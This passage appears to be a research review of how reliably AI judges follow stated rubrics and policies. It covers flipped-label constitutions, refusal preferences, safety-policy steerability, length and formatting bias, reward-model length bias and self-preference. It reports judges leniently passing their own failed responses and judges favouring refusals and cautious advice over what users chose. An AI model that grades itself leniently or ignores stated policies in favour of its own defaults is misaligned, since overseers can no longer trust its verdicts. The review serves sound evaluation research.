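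### Constitutions that explain reversed preferences

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI by starting with preference labels and searching for a short constitution that would lead a judge to the same labels. A language model proposes principles that could explain why one response in each pair of responses won. The program removes near-duplicates, has the model apply each remaining principle to all the pairs, and ranks the principles by how many more labels they get right than wrong. The top five usually become the constitution.

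Researchers can use the method to test whether a judge follows its default preferences by supplying labels that contradict them. Findeis and colleagues first did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo and three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs each. In the first dataset, the truthful, helpful or polite response always won. The second reversed those labels. The third used choices on which they expected the model to be neutral, such as cats over dogs. Without a constitution, GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with 100% of the labels in the first dataset, 0% in the second and 38% in the third. With a constitution, it agreed with 92%, 84% and 87%, respectively.

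So even this older model usually picked the rude or false answer when the constitution required it. But the test was easy, because the 30 reversed pairs repeated only three questions and the constitutions came from the same pairs that the judge then labelled. One constitution included an instruction to pick the response with incorrect details about the US capital, the subject of a third of the pairs.

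#### The flipped AlpacaEval test

A harder test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 response pairs, each labelled by four people. Findeis and colleagues flipped the majority label for each pair, so that the less popular response became the winner. GPT-4o wrote a constitution from 65 of the flipped pairs, and the judges labelled 65 others. A larger version used 324 pairs for each step. The table gives average agreement with the flipped labels over six runs.

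| Judge | Test pairs | No constitution | With constitution | If it reversed every default verdict | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 26.9% | 66.4% | 73.1% | about 85% |
| GPT-4o | 324 | 33.8% | 61.5% | 66.2% | about 85% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 | 35.9% | 39.5% | 64.1% | about 13% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 324 | 45.8% | 54.2% | 54.2% | about 100% |

The last two columns compare each gain with the gain from reversing every default verdict. In the smaller test, GPT-4o agreed with 26.9% of the flipped labels by default. If it had reversed every verdict, it would have agreed with the other 73.1% instead, a gain of 46.2 points. The constitution produced a gain of 39.5 points, about 85% of that.

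A judge that guessed would agree with 50% of the labels and so cover half the distance, which makes 85% less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o may have reversed its default on about 85% of pairs and kept it on the rest, or reversed it on about 71% and guessed on the others. The averages fit both explanations, and the prompt did tell the judge to choose at random when no rule applied.

Neither of GPT-3.5-Turbo's two results suggests that it followed the constitution well, although they look contradictory. In the smaller test, it used the same constitutions as GPT-4o and still agreed with fewer than half of the labels. In the larger test, its default was close to chance, so a complete reversal amounted to a change of only 8 points, and its final 54.2% was not far above chance.

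The results are also imprecise. The test set had only 65 pairs, and GPT-4o's agreement ranged from 54% to 72% across the six runs. Besides lacking the constitution, the baseline prompt differed in asking GPT-4o to rank models for a leaderboard according to human preference.

A more basic problem is that the flipped labels show which response people disliked, not which one fits the constitution better. A five-sentence constitution cannot capture every reason behind 65 labels, so when GPT-4o disagreed with a flipped label, it may have been applying the constitution correctly. The best-performing constitution favoured "incorrect or nonsensical logic", but it also favoured key takeaways listed clearly and concisely, which most judges would prefer anyway. The quality of the principles mattered. When Findeis and colleagues chose them without testing them first, GPT-4o's agreement fell to 40.8%.

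High agreement can also mislead. Leaving duplicate principles in the constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement to 70.0%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to the model's values may bring out an "opposite persona" that picks the worse response even where no principle applies. Such a judge would score well here while making little use of the individual principles.

#### Other judges and ordinary disagreements

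Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o's most successful constitution to two models from another company. Agreement rose from 24.2% to 58.9% for Claude 3 Opus and from 36.9% to 59.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 26.2% to 70.0% for GPT-4o itself. Opus moved about two-thirds of the way to a complete reversal of its default choices, and Haiku almost nine-tenths, though Haiku's default was weaker to begin with. The constitution therefore worked across model families, but this was a single constitution on the same small test.

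Most real disagreements are milder than a complete reversal. PRISM is a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries, and Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two groups of its raters. One group's constitutions mostly asked for concise answers, while the other's more often asked for detail. On the second group's 80 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 61.5% of the labels when given that group's constitution and 37.9% when given the other group's. The responses were the same in both cases, so changing the constitution must have changed at least 23.6% of the verdicts. The constitutions came from the same pairs as the labels, so these figures may not hold for new pairs, but GPT-4o did respond to a sensible change in the text.

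### Do judges prefer refusals?

Safety training might make AI judges prefer, by default, responses that refuse to answer. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, studied this preference using 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers to their question. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs. A trained classifier identified ethical refusals, which cite harm or legality, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current news.

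Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons when users judged, 31% when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama judged. Both models judged refusals less harshly than users did, but refusals still lost more often than they won, losing 50% of the time with GPT-4o and 58% with Llama. Part of the gap in win rates comes from ties, which users declared in 41% of these comparisons and GPT-4o in 19%.

In a regression that controlled for response length and for whether the other response also refused, an ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by about 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. The model judges were therefore more lenient than users toward refusals on moral grounds, but not toward unhelpful answers in general. Pasch suspects that safety training explains the leniency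 but could not test this.

Pasch used one general judging prompt throughout and never varied a rubric. The study therefore shows that the judges have a default preference, but not that they follow it over principles they are given. The judges were not told to predict what users would choose, and Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the judges were right.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) found smaller gaps in newer judges. They collected 27,734 pairs of responses that people had already judged, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the same responses. They used a small neural network to find recurring differences between the paired responses, without starting from a list of suspected biases, and had GPT-5.1 describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each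 difference changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length and the other differences constant.

One of these differences was whether a response fulfilled or refused a potentially sensitive request. Fulfilling the request helped a response about 4 points less with Claude than with people, while the other two judges were closer to people. For inappropriate or harmful requests, the gap was about 6 points for both Claude and GPT-5.1. Pasch found gaps of 20 points for GPT-4o and 9 for Llama, but the datasets and calculations differ too much to conclude that judges' extra preference for refusals has shrunk.

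Caution can also influence verdicts on ordinary advice. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 favoured answers that clarified the facts or explained formal procedures, rather than suggesting surveillance equipment or a lawsuit, about 16 points more than Reddit users did. Across the legal and academic questions, GPT-5.1 and the users agreed on only about 30% of pairs, which is worse than chance and means their preferences were in many respects opposite.

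Wedgwood and colleagues did not vary a rubric either. A judge with any of these preferences might still drop that preference if instructed in the rubric to reward answers over refusals.

### Safety policies that contradict the judge

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) varied the written standard. Their judges read a user's request, in some tests with a model's response, and labelled it safe or unsafe under a policy in the prompt. The researchers define *steerability* as the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when a different policy replaces the original. This measure is informative because human annotators had recorded each item's topic and severity, so the researchers could calculate the correct verdict under each policy and the share of verdicts that should change.

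The standard policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. It treated neutral information on most of these topics as safe and more serious content as unsafe. The judges also worked under four other conditions:

- **No policy:** the prompt asked for a verdict without defining "unsafe".
- **Mixed policy:** all self-harm content was safe and all sexual content was unsafe.
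- **Strict policy:** any mention of a listed topic was unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm.
- **Sports policy:** only mentions of ball sports were unsafe.

Ten of the 13 judges were general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and the other three were trained specifically to classify unsafe content. Each judged every item five times. The main dataset contained 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Another had 194 English requests built around slang and events from after July 2024.

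Removing the standard policy changed average accuracy by no more than about 2 points, so the judges' defaults were evidently already close to that policy. When the mixed or strict policy replaced it, the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests, although more than 15% should have changed. They therefore made at most a third of the necessary changes, and probably fewer, because the 5% includes changes in the wrong direction.

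#### Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with numbers

Alloula and colleagues then described the same policies without mentioning safety and asked the judges to sort each item into category 1 or category 2. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy as they did with the safety wording. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe items and the accuracy on unsafe items. Guessing would score 50%.

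| Material | Standard policy, safety labels | Mixed policy, safety labels | Mixed policy, numbers | Strict policy, safety labels | Strict policy, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 67.2% | 57.5% | 68.1% | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Multilingual requests with responses | 72.6% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 49.4% |
| Recent slang and events, requests | 66.4% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
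| Recent slang and events, with responses | 65.7% | 66.8% | 69.0% | 62.1% | 69.4% |

The first row has the clearest evidence that judges follow their own defaults. When they answered with safety labels, their accuracy on the multilingual requests was almost 10 points lower under the mixed policy than under the standard one. When they answered with numbers, it was 68.1% under both policies. The judges could understand the requests and apply the unusual rule, but mostly failed to do so when they had to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

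The other results in the table are less consistent. Accuracy fell by 4 points or less in several cases and rose slightly for the mixed policy on slang requests with responses. Numbers improved accuracy on all four kinds of material under the mixed policy, but on only two under the strict policy. On the multilingual requests with responses, they lowered accuracy under the strict policy to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

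The two prompts also differed in more than their labels. The safety version made an item unsafe if it was "high-severity", and the mixed policy stated that self-harm content was always low-severity. A judge may resist that statement because it sounds false. The numbered version directly stated which content belonged in each category, so the judge did not have to accept an odd claim about severity. The standard policy was about equally easy to apply in both versions, which suggests that the simpler layout did not help in general, but it could still have helped with the unusual rules. Changing only the two answer words would isolate the effect of the labels.

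#### The sports policy

Most judges applied the sports policy to conversations about sport and other harmless subjects with more than 95% accuracy. This shows that they could follow an arbitrary definition of "unsafe" when it didn't conflict with their values.

The more demanding version applied the same policy to the multilingual requests. None of these mentioned ball sports, so all of them counted as safe, even the plainly harmful ones. Most judges labelled every request correctly. Tiny Aya (a small Cohere model), the two Claude models and one of the specialised classifiers mislabelled more than 15% of the requests, and the error rate among the general models reached 45%. About 40% of the requests were unsafe under the standard policy, so a judge that ignored the sports policy and applied ordinary safety standards would get roughly the same error rate as the worst performers.

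The success of the other judges makes it less clear that rigid values cause the failures. These judges called harmful requests safe when the policy was about something else, but did worse when it was a familiar list of harms with a few entries changed. They may have recognised the list and applied the version they already knew. Alloula and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The judges did use new text when they had no established view. Adding explanations of unfamiliar terms to requests about recent slang raised the judges' average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. Explanations taken from other requests had almost no effect.

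#### Specialised classifiers and general models

Two of the three specialised classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, did much worse than the other judges on the sports conversations. Nemotron was also the one that kept flagging harmful requests under the sports policy. Alloula and colleagues suggest that safety training made both models' criteria for unsafe content particularly rigid, and note that the developers may have wanted the models to resist changed instructions.

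The third, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-safeguard, is not listed among the failures. OpenAI trained it to label content according to a policy, which may explain the difference, but three models are too few to tell. General models also differed, with GPT-5.2 consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Judges that adapted better to the mixed policy tended to adapt better to the strict one too, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. Steerability was not reliably related to accuracy under the standard policy, so a developer cannot find a steerable judge by choosing the one whose labels best match human labels.

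### Stricter and more lenient versions of one policy

A flip rate of 5% seems hard to reconcile with the 32% to 71% that *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found when it switched judges from a strict policy to a lenient one. The judges assessed records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Both policies covered the same risks, but the strict one required judges to condemn any violation, and the lenient one only clear and significant violations. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5% of its verdicts, GPT-5.4-mini 61.5%, GPT-5.6-sol 59%, Gemini 3 Flash 35% and Claude Haiku 4.5 32%.

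The choice of items explains part of the difference. Human annotators labelled each record by both a strict and a lenient standard, and the researchers chose their main sample so that the two labels differed for half of the records. If the 200 records in this test had the same balance, a judge that applied the policies correctly would have changed about half of its verdicts. DeepSeek would then have overreacted to the lenient policy and Claude Haiku would have underreacted. Nearly all the changes were in the same direction, which shows that the judges became more lenient but not whether they did so on the right records.

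The lenient policy was also ordinary. A company might well write either version, and a judge can switch between them without calling a question about a suicide helpline unsafe or a harmful request safe. Alloula and colleagues asked for verdicts that conflict much more directly with safety training. Judges seem to adapt readily when a policy changes how severe a violation must be, but much less readily when it changes what counts as a violation.

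The same study rewrote the policies to test whether wording alone could change the verdicts. Three annotators had to confirm that each rewrite kept the policy's original meaning. The rewrites changed up to 10.4% of verdicts beyond the variation between identical runs, depending on the judge and the type of edit. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts.

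The reported results do not support the researchers' conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. Averaged over the equivalent rewrites, the excess flip rate over identical runs was 7.6% for Gemini and 3.6% for Claude Haiku, the two judges that responded least to the lenient policy. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the five, showed no excess but changed 59% of its verdicts when the threshold changed. The researchers still rate it "fragile", largely because 31% of its flips occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. Because it showed no excess, random variation is enough to explain those flips.

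## Studies of length and polish under a stated rubric

Judges might follow a rubric that asks for short, plain answers more readily than a policy that declares self-harm content safe, because the rubric does not conflict with their safety training. This is hard to measure because longer responses often satisfy more of a rubric's criteria. If a rubric gives a point for each of ten facts, a 400-word answer will usually earn more points than a 100-word one, so a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will usually pick the longer answer, as will a judge that simply favours length.

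Most studies of length and style also keep the instructions fixed and vary only the responses. They can measure a bias, but testing whether the judge would drop it when instructed to requires changing the rubric.

### Criterion scores and the overall winner

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to score answers separately on five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and to name an overall winner. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares a model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. They told the judge in the prompt to use no other criteria and specifically not to favour longer responses, but did not say how to weight the five criteria.

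Feuer and colleagues then compared the models' overall scores with their scores on each criterion. Averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness. They conclude that judges reweight the criteria, favouring style and completeness and nearly ignoring conciseness.

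The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because equal weights could produce a similar pattern. Suppose four criteria always rise and fall together and the fifth is unrelated to them. An equally weighted average of all five would have a correlation of 0.97 with each of the four and only 0.24 with the fifth. If the fifth had a correlation of −0.1 with the others, its correlation with the average would drop to 0.15. Concise answers tend to be less complete, and the models ranged from one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4, so most qualities other than conciseness would have improved together. In 12,000 individual judgments by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style did largely move together.

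The rubric asked for varied, conversational writing and named long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries as faults. Yet one small model outranked GPT-4 with answers that Feuer and colleagues describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. A published answer from the top-scoring model opens with "What a fantastic idea!", lists 24 points and closes with a summary. Style scores tracked overall scores almost perfectly, so the judges must have given high style scores to the kind of writing the rubric warned against.

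#### Altering the responses

Feuer and colleagues also altered the top-scoring model's answers and measured how far its score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini also made the alterations, except for the factual changes, which the researchers made themselves.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score | What the rubric called for |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% | Lower style score |
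| One important fact made false | 13% | Lower correctness score |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% | Higher conciseness score, but lower completeness score if content was lost |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% | Lower style score |

The judge was right to penalise sarcasm, because the rubric asked for a friendly tone. The penalty was seven times as large as the one for a false fact, but sarcasm was also a larger change. It ran through the whole answer, while the published example of a factual error reversed one of the 24 points. The judge may have missed some of the factual errors, rather than detected them and given style more weight.

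The shortened answers come closest to testing whether the judge follows the rubric over a preference for length. The prompt stated that short answers typically score higher on both conciseness and correctness, but the model's score fell by 63% when its answers were shortened. Some of that drop was deserved, because the rewriting instructions said to remove "helpful tips and commentary", so the short versions lost explanations and examples as well as filler.

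Other results from the same study suggest that the judges did not simply prefer more text. Adding references to a different model's answers lowered that model's score by 48% or 49%, depending on the method, and the judge often criticised the citations as unnecessary. When Feuer and colleagues varied parts of the benchmark, the judge's instructions and the choice of comparison answers affected the results most. The judges therefore responded to the prompt, although the main experiments never changed what the rubric asked for.

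### Adding detail to the rubric

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) varied how much instruction the judge received. A generic prompt asked for a quality score from 1 to 5. A second added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and a third also defined the criterion and described each score level. The study used 34 criteria from eight datasets with human ratings, and measured how closely each judge's scores correlated with those ratings.

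They compared the prompts with *perplexity*, a measure of how predictable a model finds a text, which involves no instructions at all. The model reads the response and assigns a probability to each successive piece of text (a word or part of one). For *N* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N))

Perplexity is lower for text that is more predictable to a language model. For example, it is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4. If perplexity matches human ratings as well as a judge's scores do, the judge may be rewarding familiar-looking text instead of applying the rubric.

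| Judge | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not available | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

GPT-4 Turbo improved almost as much when the prompt only named the criterion as when it included the full rubric. Mistral's scores never matched human ratings as well as its perplexity did. On criteria about the quality of the text itself, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51 on average, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. The gap was widest for readability, at 0.73 for perplexity and 0.34 for judges given the full rubric.

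The rubric helped more when the criterion was less familiar or the task was harder. The average correlation rose from 0.19 with the generic prompt to 0.34 with the full rubric on one set of generated stories, where the criteria included surprise, and from 0.29 to 0.39 on step-by-step reasoning problems. The correlation for harmlessness rose from 0.49 to 0.75 to 0.93 as the prompt grew more detailed.

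Murugadoss and colleagues changed a rubric's detail but never its meaning, so these results do not show that judges ignore rubrics. Adding a definition of "fluency" would not help a judge that already understood the word as the human raters did, or one that ignored the definition. Telling these two judges apart would require a rubric that defines fluency in an unusual way.

When rating logical correctness, every judge except GPT-4 gave mostly high scores, even to wrong solutions. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be able to solve a problem before it can grade the solution, which would explain some of the low correlations without a preference for polished writing. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings on this criterion was 0.68, twice that of Llama 3 70B.

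#### When the judge supplies its own definition

A judge may also misinterpret a criterion it is given. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, which found that judges often relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the prompt's instructions, particularly for popular criteria. Judges also tend to confuse criteria with one another, such as fluency and relevance. This could explain why naming a criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo almost as much as defining it, and why the judges in Feuer and colleagues' experiment rewarded a style that their rubric discouraged.

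Judges sometimes have to rely on their own idea of a quality such as fluency because researchers don't define it for them. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three studies that had judges rate fluency on the same set of news summaries. The original human raters were told to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One study reused that definition, another wrote its own, and the third just asked which summary was more fluent. If a judge given no definition disagrees with the human raters, the cause may be the missing definition rather than a failure to follow instructions.

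### Padding without new content

Padding makes a response longer without adding anything a rubric should reward, so it separates the effect of length from that of content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was meant to be a padded version of the other. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The expanded versions added no new facts, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie.

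Soumik also used 25 control pairs in which the longer answer was better. Each pair matched a complete answer, averaging 485 words, with a version cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that favours length should pick the longer answer in both sets, while one that attends to content should pick it only in the control pairs.

The middle columns of the table show how much more often the longer answer won than the shorter one on the padded pairs, in percentage points.

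| Judge | Padded pairs, plain prompt | Padded pairs, reasoning first | Padded pairs, rubric and reasoning | Control pairs correct, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +44 | +46 | +56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +40 | +32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +32 | +36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +26 | +28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +6 | +14 | 100% |

The plain prompt had no rubric, so it measured the judges' default preferences. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured length, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Only Claude Sonnet 4 noticeably penalised padding, and its −12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could be chance. The control pairs are most informative for Claude and GPT-4o, because they show that neither judge simply preferred short answers or failed to notice missing content. The controls are less informative for the other three, since a judge that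 always picked the longer answer would score perfectly on them.

Adding a rubric did not remove the preference for length. Soumik ran a combined prompt, which asked for rubric scores and written reasoning, in both orders. Four of the five judges favoured the longer answer more than they had under the plain prompt, and Claude's slight preference for the shorter answer reversed. However, the rubric listed accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth, none of which rewarded brevity, and a judge could easily take extra explanation as a sign of completeness or depth. The written reasoning could also explain some of the shift, because GPT-4o's preference changed almost as much when it had to reason first without a rubric.

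Testing whether judges follow their own defaults would require judging the same padded pairs under two rubrics, one that calls for brevity and one that calls for detail. The closest evidence comes from the PRISM experiment by Findeis and colleagues, in which GPT-4o changed some of its verdicts when given a constitution that called for detail more often. Judges can therefore respond to instructions about length, at least to some extent.

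#### Is padding ever empty?

In 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs, the answer meant to be padded was shorter than the original. Soumik counted a preference for whichever answer was actually longer. This measures a preference for length correctly, but padding made the answer longer in only 34 pairs.

Chen and colleagues tried to pad scientific claims without changing their meaning, but their model added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add an assertion that the evidence may not support. In 67.4% of the first batch of 46 padded or elaborated claims, most annotators thought the edit had changed how much was being claimed. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 10.9%, but one of the three annotators still often thought that added detail changed the claim. Chen and colleagues excluded both padding and elaboration from their results. A judge that reacts to padding may likewise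 be reacting to the meaning of the added words.

#### Why length can seem not to matter

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no relationship between answer length and verdicts in 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict across 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers with human votes. The highest correlation was 0.0103.

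All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21. Llama 3.3-70B had a correlation of only 0.0011 on MT-Bench, yet it favoured longer answers by 44 points on the padded pairs. These results can both be right, because a judge may strongly prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers but show little correlation on ordinary answers, which differ in many other ways. Norman and colleagues used a single rubric, so they also measured a bias without testing whether instructions could change it.

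Their correlations are still surprisingly low for this benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that a simple program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could match 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. Excluding ties, the judges agreed with 79% to 85% of the votes, so their verdicts should correlate somewhat with those features too. That correlation may come mainly from formatting rather than length.

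### Formatting, and attempts to reduce bias

Formatting affected four of Soumik's five judges more than length did, and the two effects were similar for the fifth, Llama. Soumik wrote the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. Under the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured Markdown by 76 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 72, Claude by 68, Llama by 40 and GPT-4o by 10.

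To check whether people share this preference, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Claude 83% and GPT-4o 53%. Two annotators are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap for the Gemini models is large. The judges' preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always preferred Markdown for mathematics, where structure may help the reader, but Claude had no preference in creative writing.

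Asking the judges to reason first reduced the preference for Markdown from 76 to 60 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 in Claude. The combined prompt left Gemini's preference at 74 and raised Claude's to 73. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging or telling the judge to disregard them, but did not test that instruction.

Agreement with human votes does not reliably show whether these biases have shrunk. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the combined prompt raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama, but it also strengthened all three judges' preference for longer answers on the padded pairs. The rubric alone changed each judge's agreement by at most 2.2 points, similar to the small effect of detailed rubrics that Murugadoss and colleagues found.

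The best prompt also depended on the material. On LLMBar, where the worse answer often has superficial appeal, asking Claude to reason first raised its accuracy from 74% to 87%. The combined prompt lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, partly because the combined method recorded a tie whenever the judge gave different verdicts in the two answer orders, even though one answer in every LLMBar pair is better.

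### Stable verdicts that miss changes in meaning

A judge that ignores formatting could still judge content poorly, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment on scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Their seven judges had an invariance of 0.945 and a sensitivity of 0.319. Three human annotators checked which edits changed the right answer. For example, an edit could make "may improve performance in this basin" broader ("in all basins") or more confident ("substantially and consistently improves").

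Harmless edits rarely changed a verdict. Format changes altered it in 2.9% of cases, changes of register (such as a more formal tone) in 5.3%, and reordering in 8.4%. This invariance is partly a product of the method, because the judges gave graded scores and Chen and colleagues chose each judge's cut-off so that invariance was at least 0.90. The experiment measured how many real changes the judges could detect at that level of invariance.

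The judges' sensitivity varied widely, from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They detected broader claims (38.3%) more often than more confident ones (26.2%). Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21.0% of the time.

Formatting had a small effect when Chen and colleagues asked a specific question about a single sentence, but Soumik found a strong preference for Markdown with a plain prompt that asked which of two whole answers was better. A specific criterion may leave less room for style to matter, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. Because Chen and colleagues kept the criterion fixed, the judges' low sensitivity to changes in meaning is not evidence that they were following a default preference. They may have failed to detect the changes.

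### Reward models that prefer short wrong answers

Training a model not to favour length can leave it with the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

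All five models had a significant length bias. An older model, based on DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers at ordinary length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was much longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long responses. Fein and colleagues think this correction went too far, but they did not train matching models with and without it, so other differences in training could also be responsible.

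A small language model had lengthened the correct answers, and any mistakes it introduced would justify some of the lower scores. But Fein and colleagues narrowed the gap by changing only how the reward models handled length. They took each model's average internal activations for long correct answers and subtracted the average for short correct ones, which gave a direction corresponding to length. Removing that direction before the model computed its score reduced the bias in both older and newer models, without making them less accurate on the original answers.

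Reward models of this kind receive no rubric, so the experiment shows a learned bias, not a failure to follow instructions. It also shows that a model with no preference for long answers may still not be judging content. Benchmarks can hide a preference for short answers. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, was designed so that models would not gain by favouring longer responses, but Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter response gives the right answer on 59.7% of its pairs.

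## Studies of judges favouring their own responses under a stated rubric

A judge can also favour a response because the judge or a related model wrote it. This counts as *self-preference* only when the favour is unjustified, since a judge that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of each response's quality.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two explanations from earlier research for why judges favour their own responses. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that judges which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Later work by Wataoka and colleagues pointed instead to judges' preference for familiar, predictable text. Both recognition and familiarity are unrelated to written criteria, so a judge that applied its criteria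 strictly would show no self-preference.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favour their own responses, using criteria for which a program established the correct verdict. Twelve models responded to the same prompts, and each then graded all twelve sets of responses, one criterion at a time, as pass or fail. The prompts came from IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas, and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems. For LiveCodeBench, each criterion was a test that the code had to pass.

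Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that a response really failed. For each judge, they took the share of its own failures that it wrongly passed and divided it by the average share it wrongly passed for unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and an average of 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient to itself and to others.

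The table also includes ratios for HealthBench, whose medical criteria are more subjective. An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Judge | LiveCodeBench, own failures passed | LiveCodeBench, others' failures passed | LiveCodeBench ratio | IFEval ratio | HealthBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54* | 1.03 | 1.16* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.03* |
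| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08* | 1.10* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17* | 1.05 | 0.80* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34* | 1.12 | 0.71* |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21* | 1.06 | 0.96* |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.06* |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30* | 1.12* |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97* | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15* | 1.47 | 1.54* |
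| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71* | 1.15 | 0.90* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78* | 0.98 | 0.93 |

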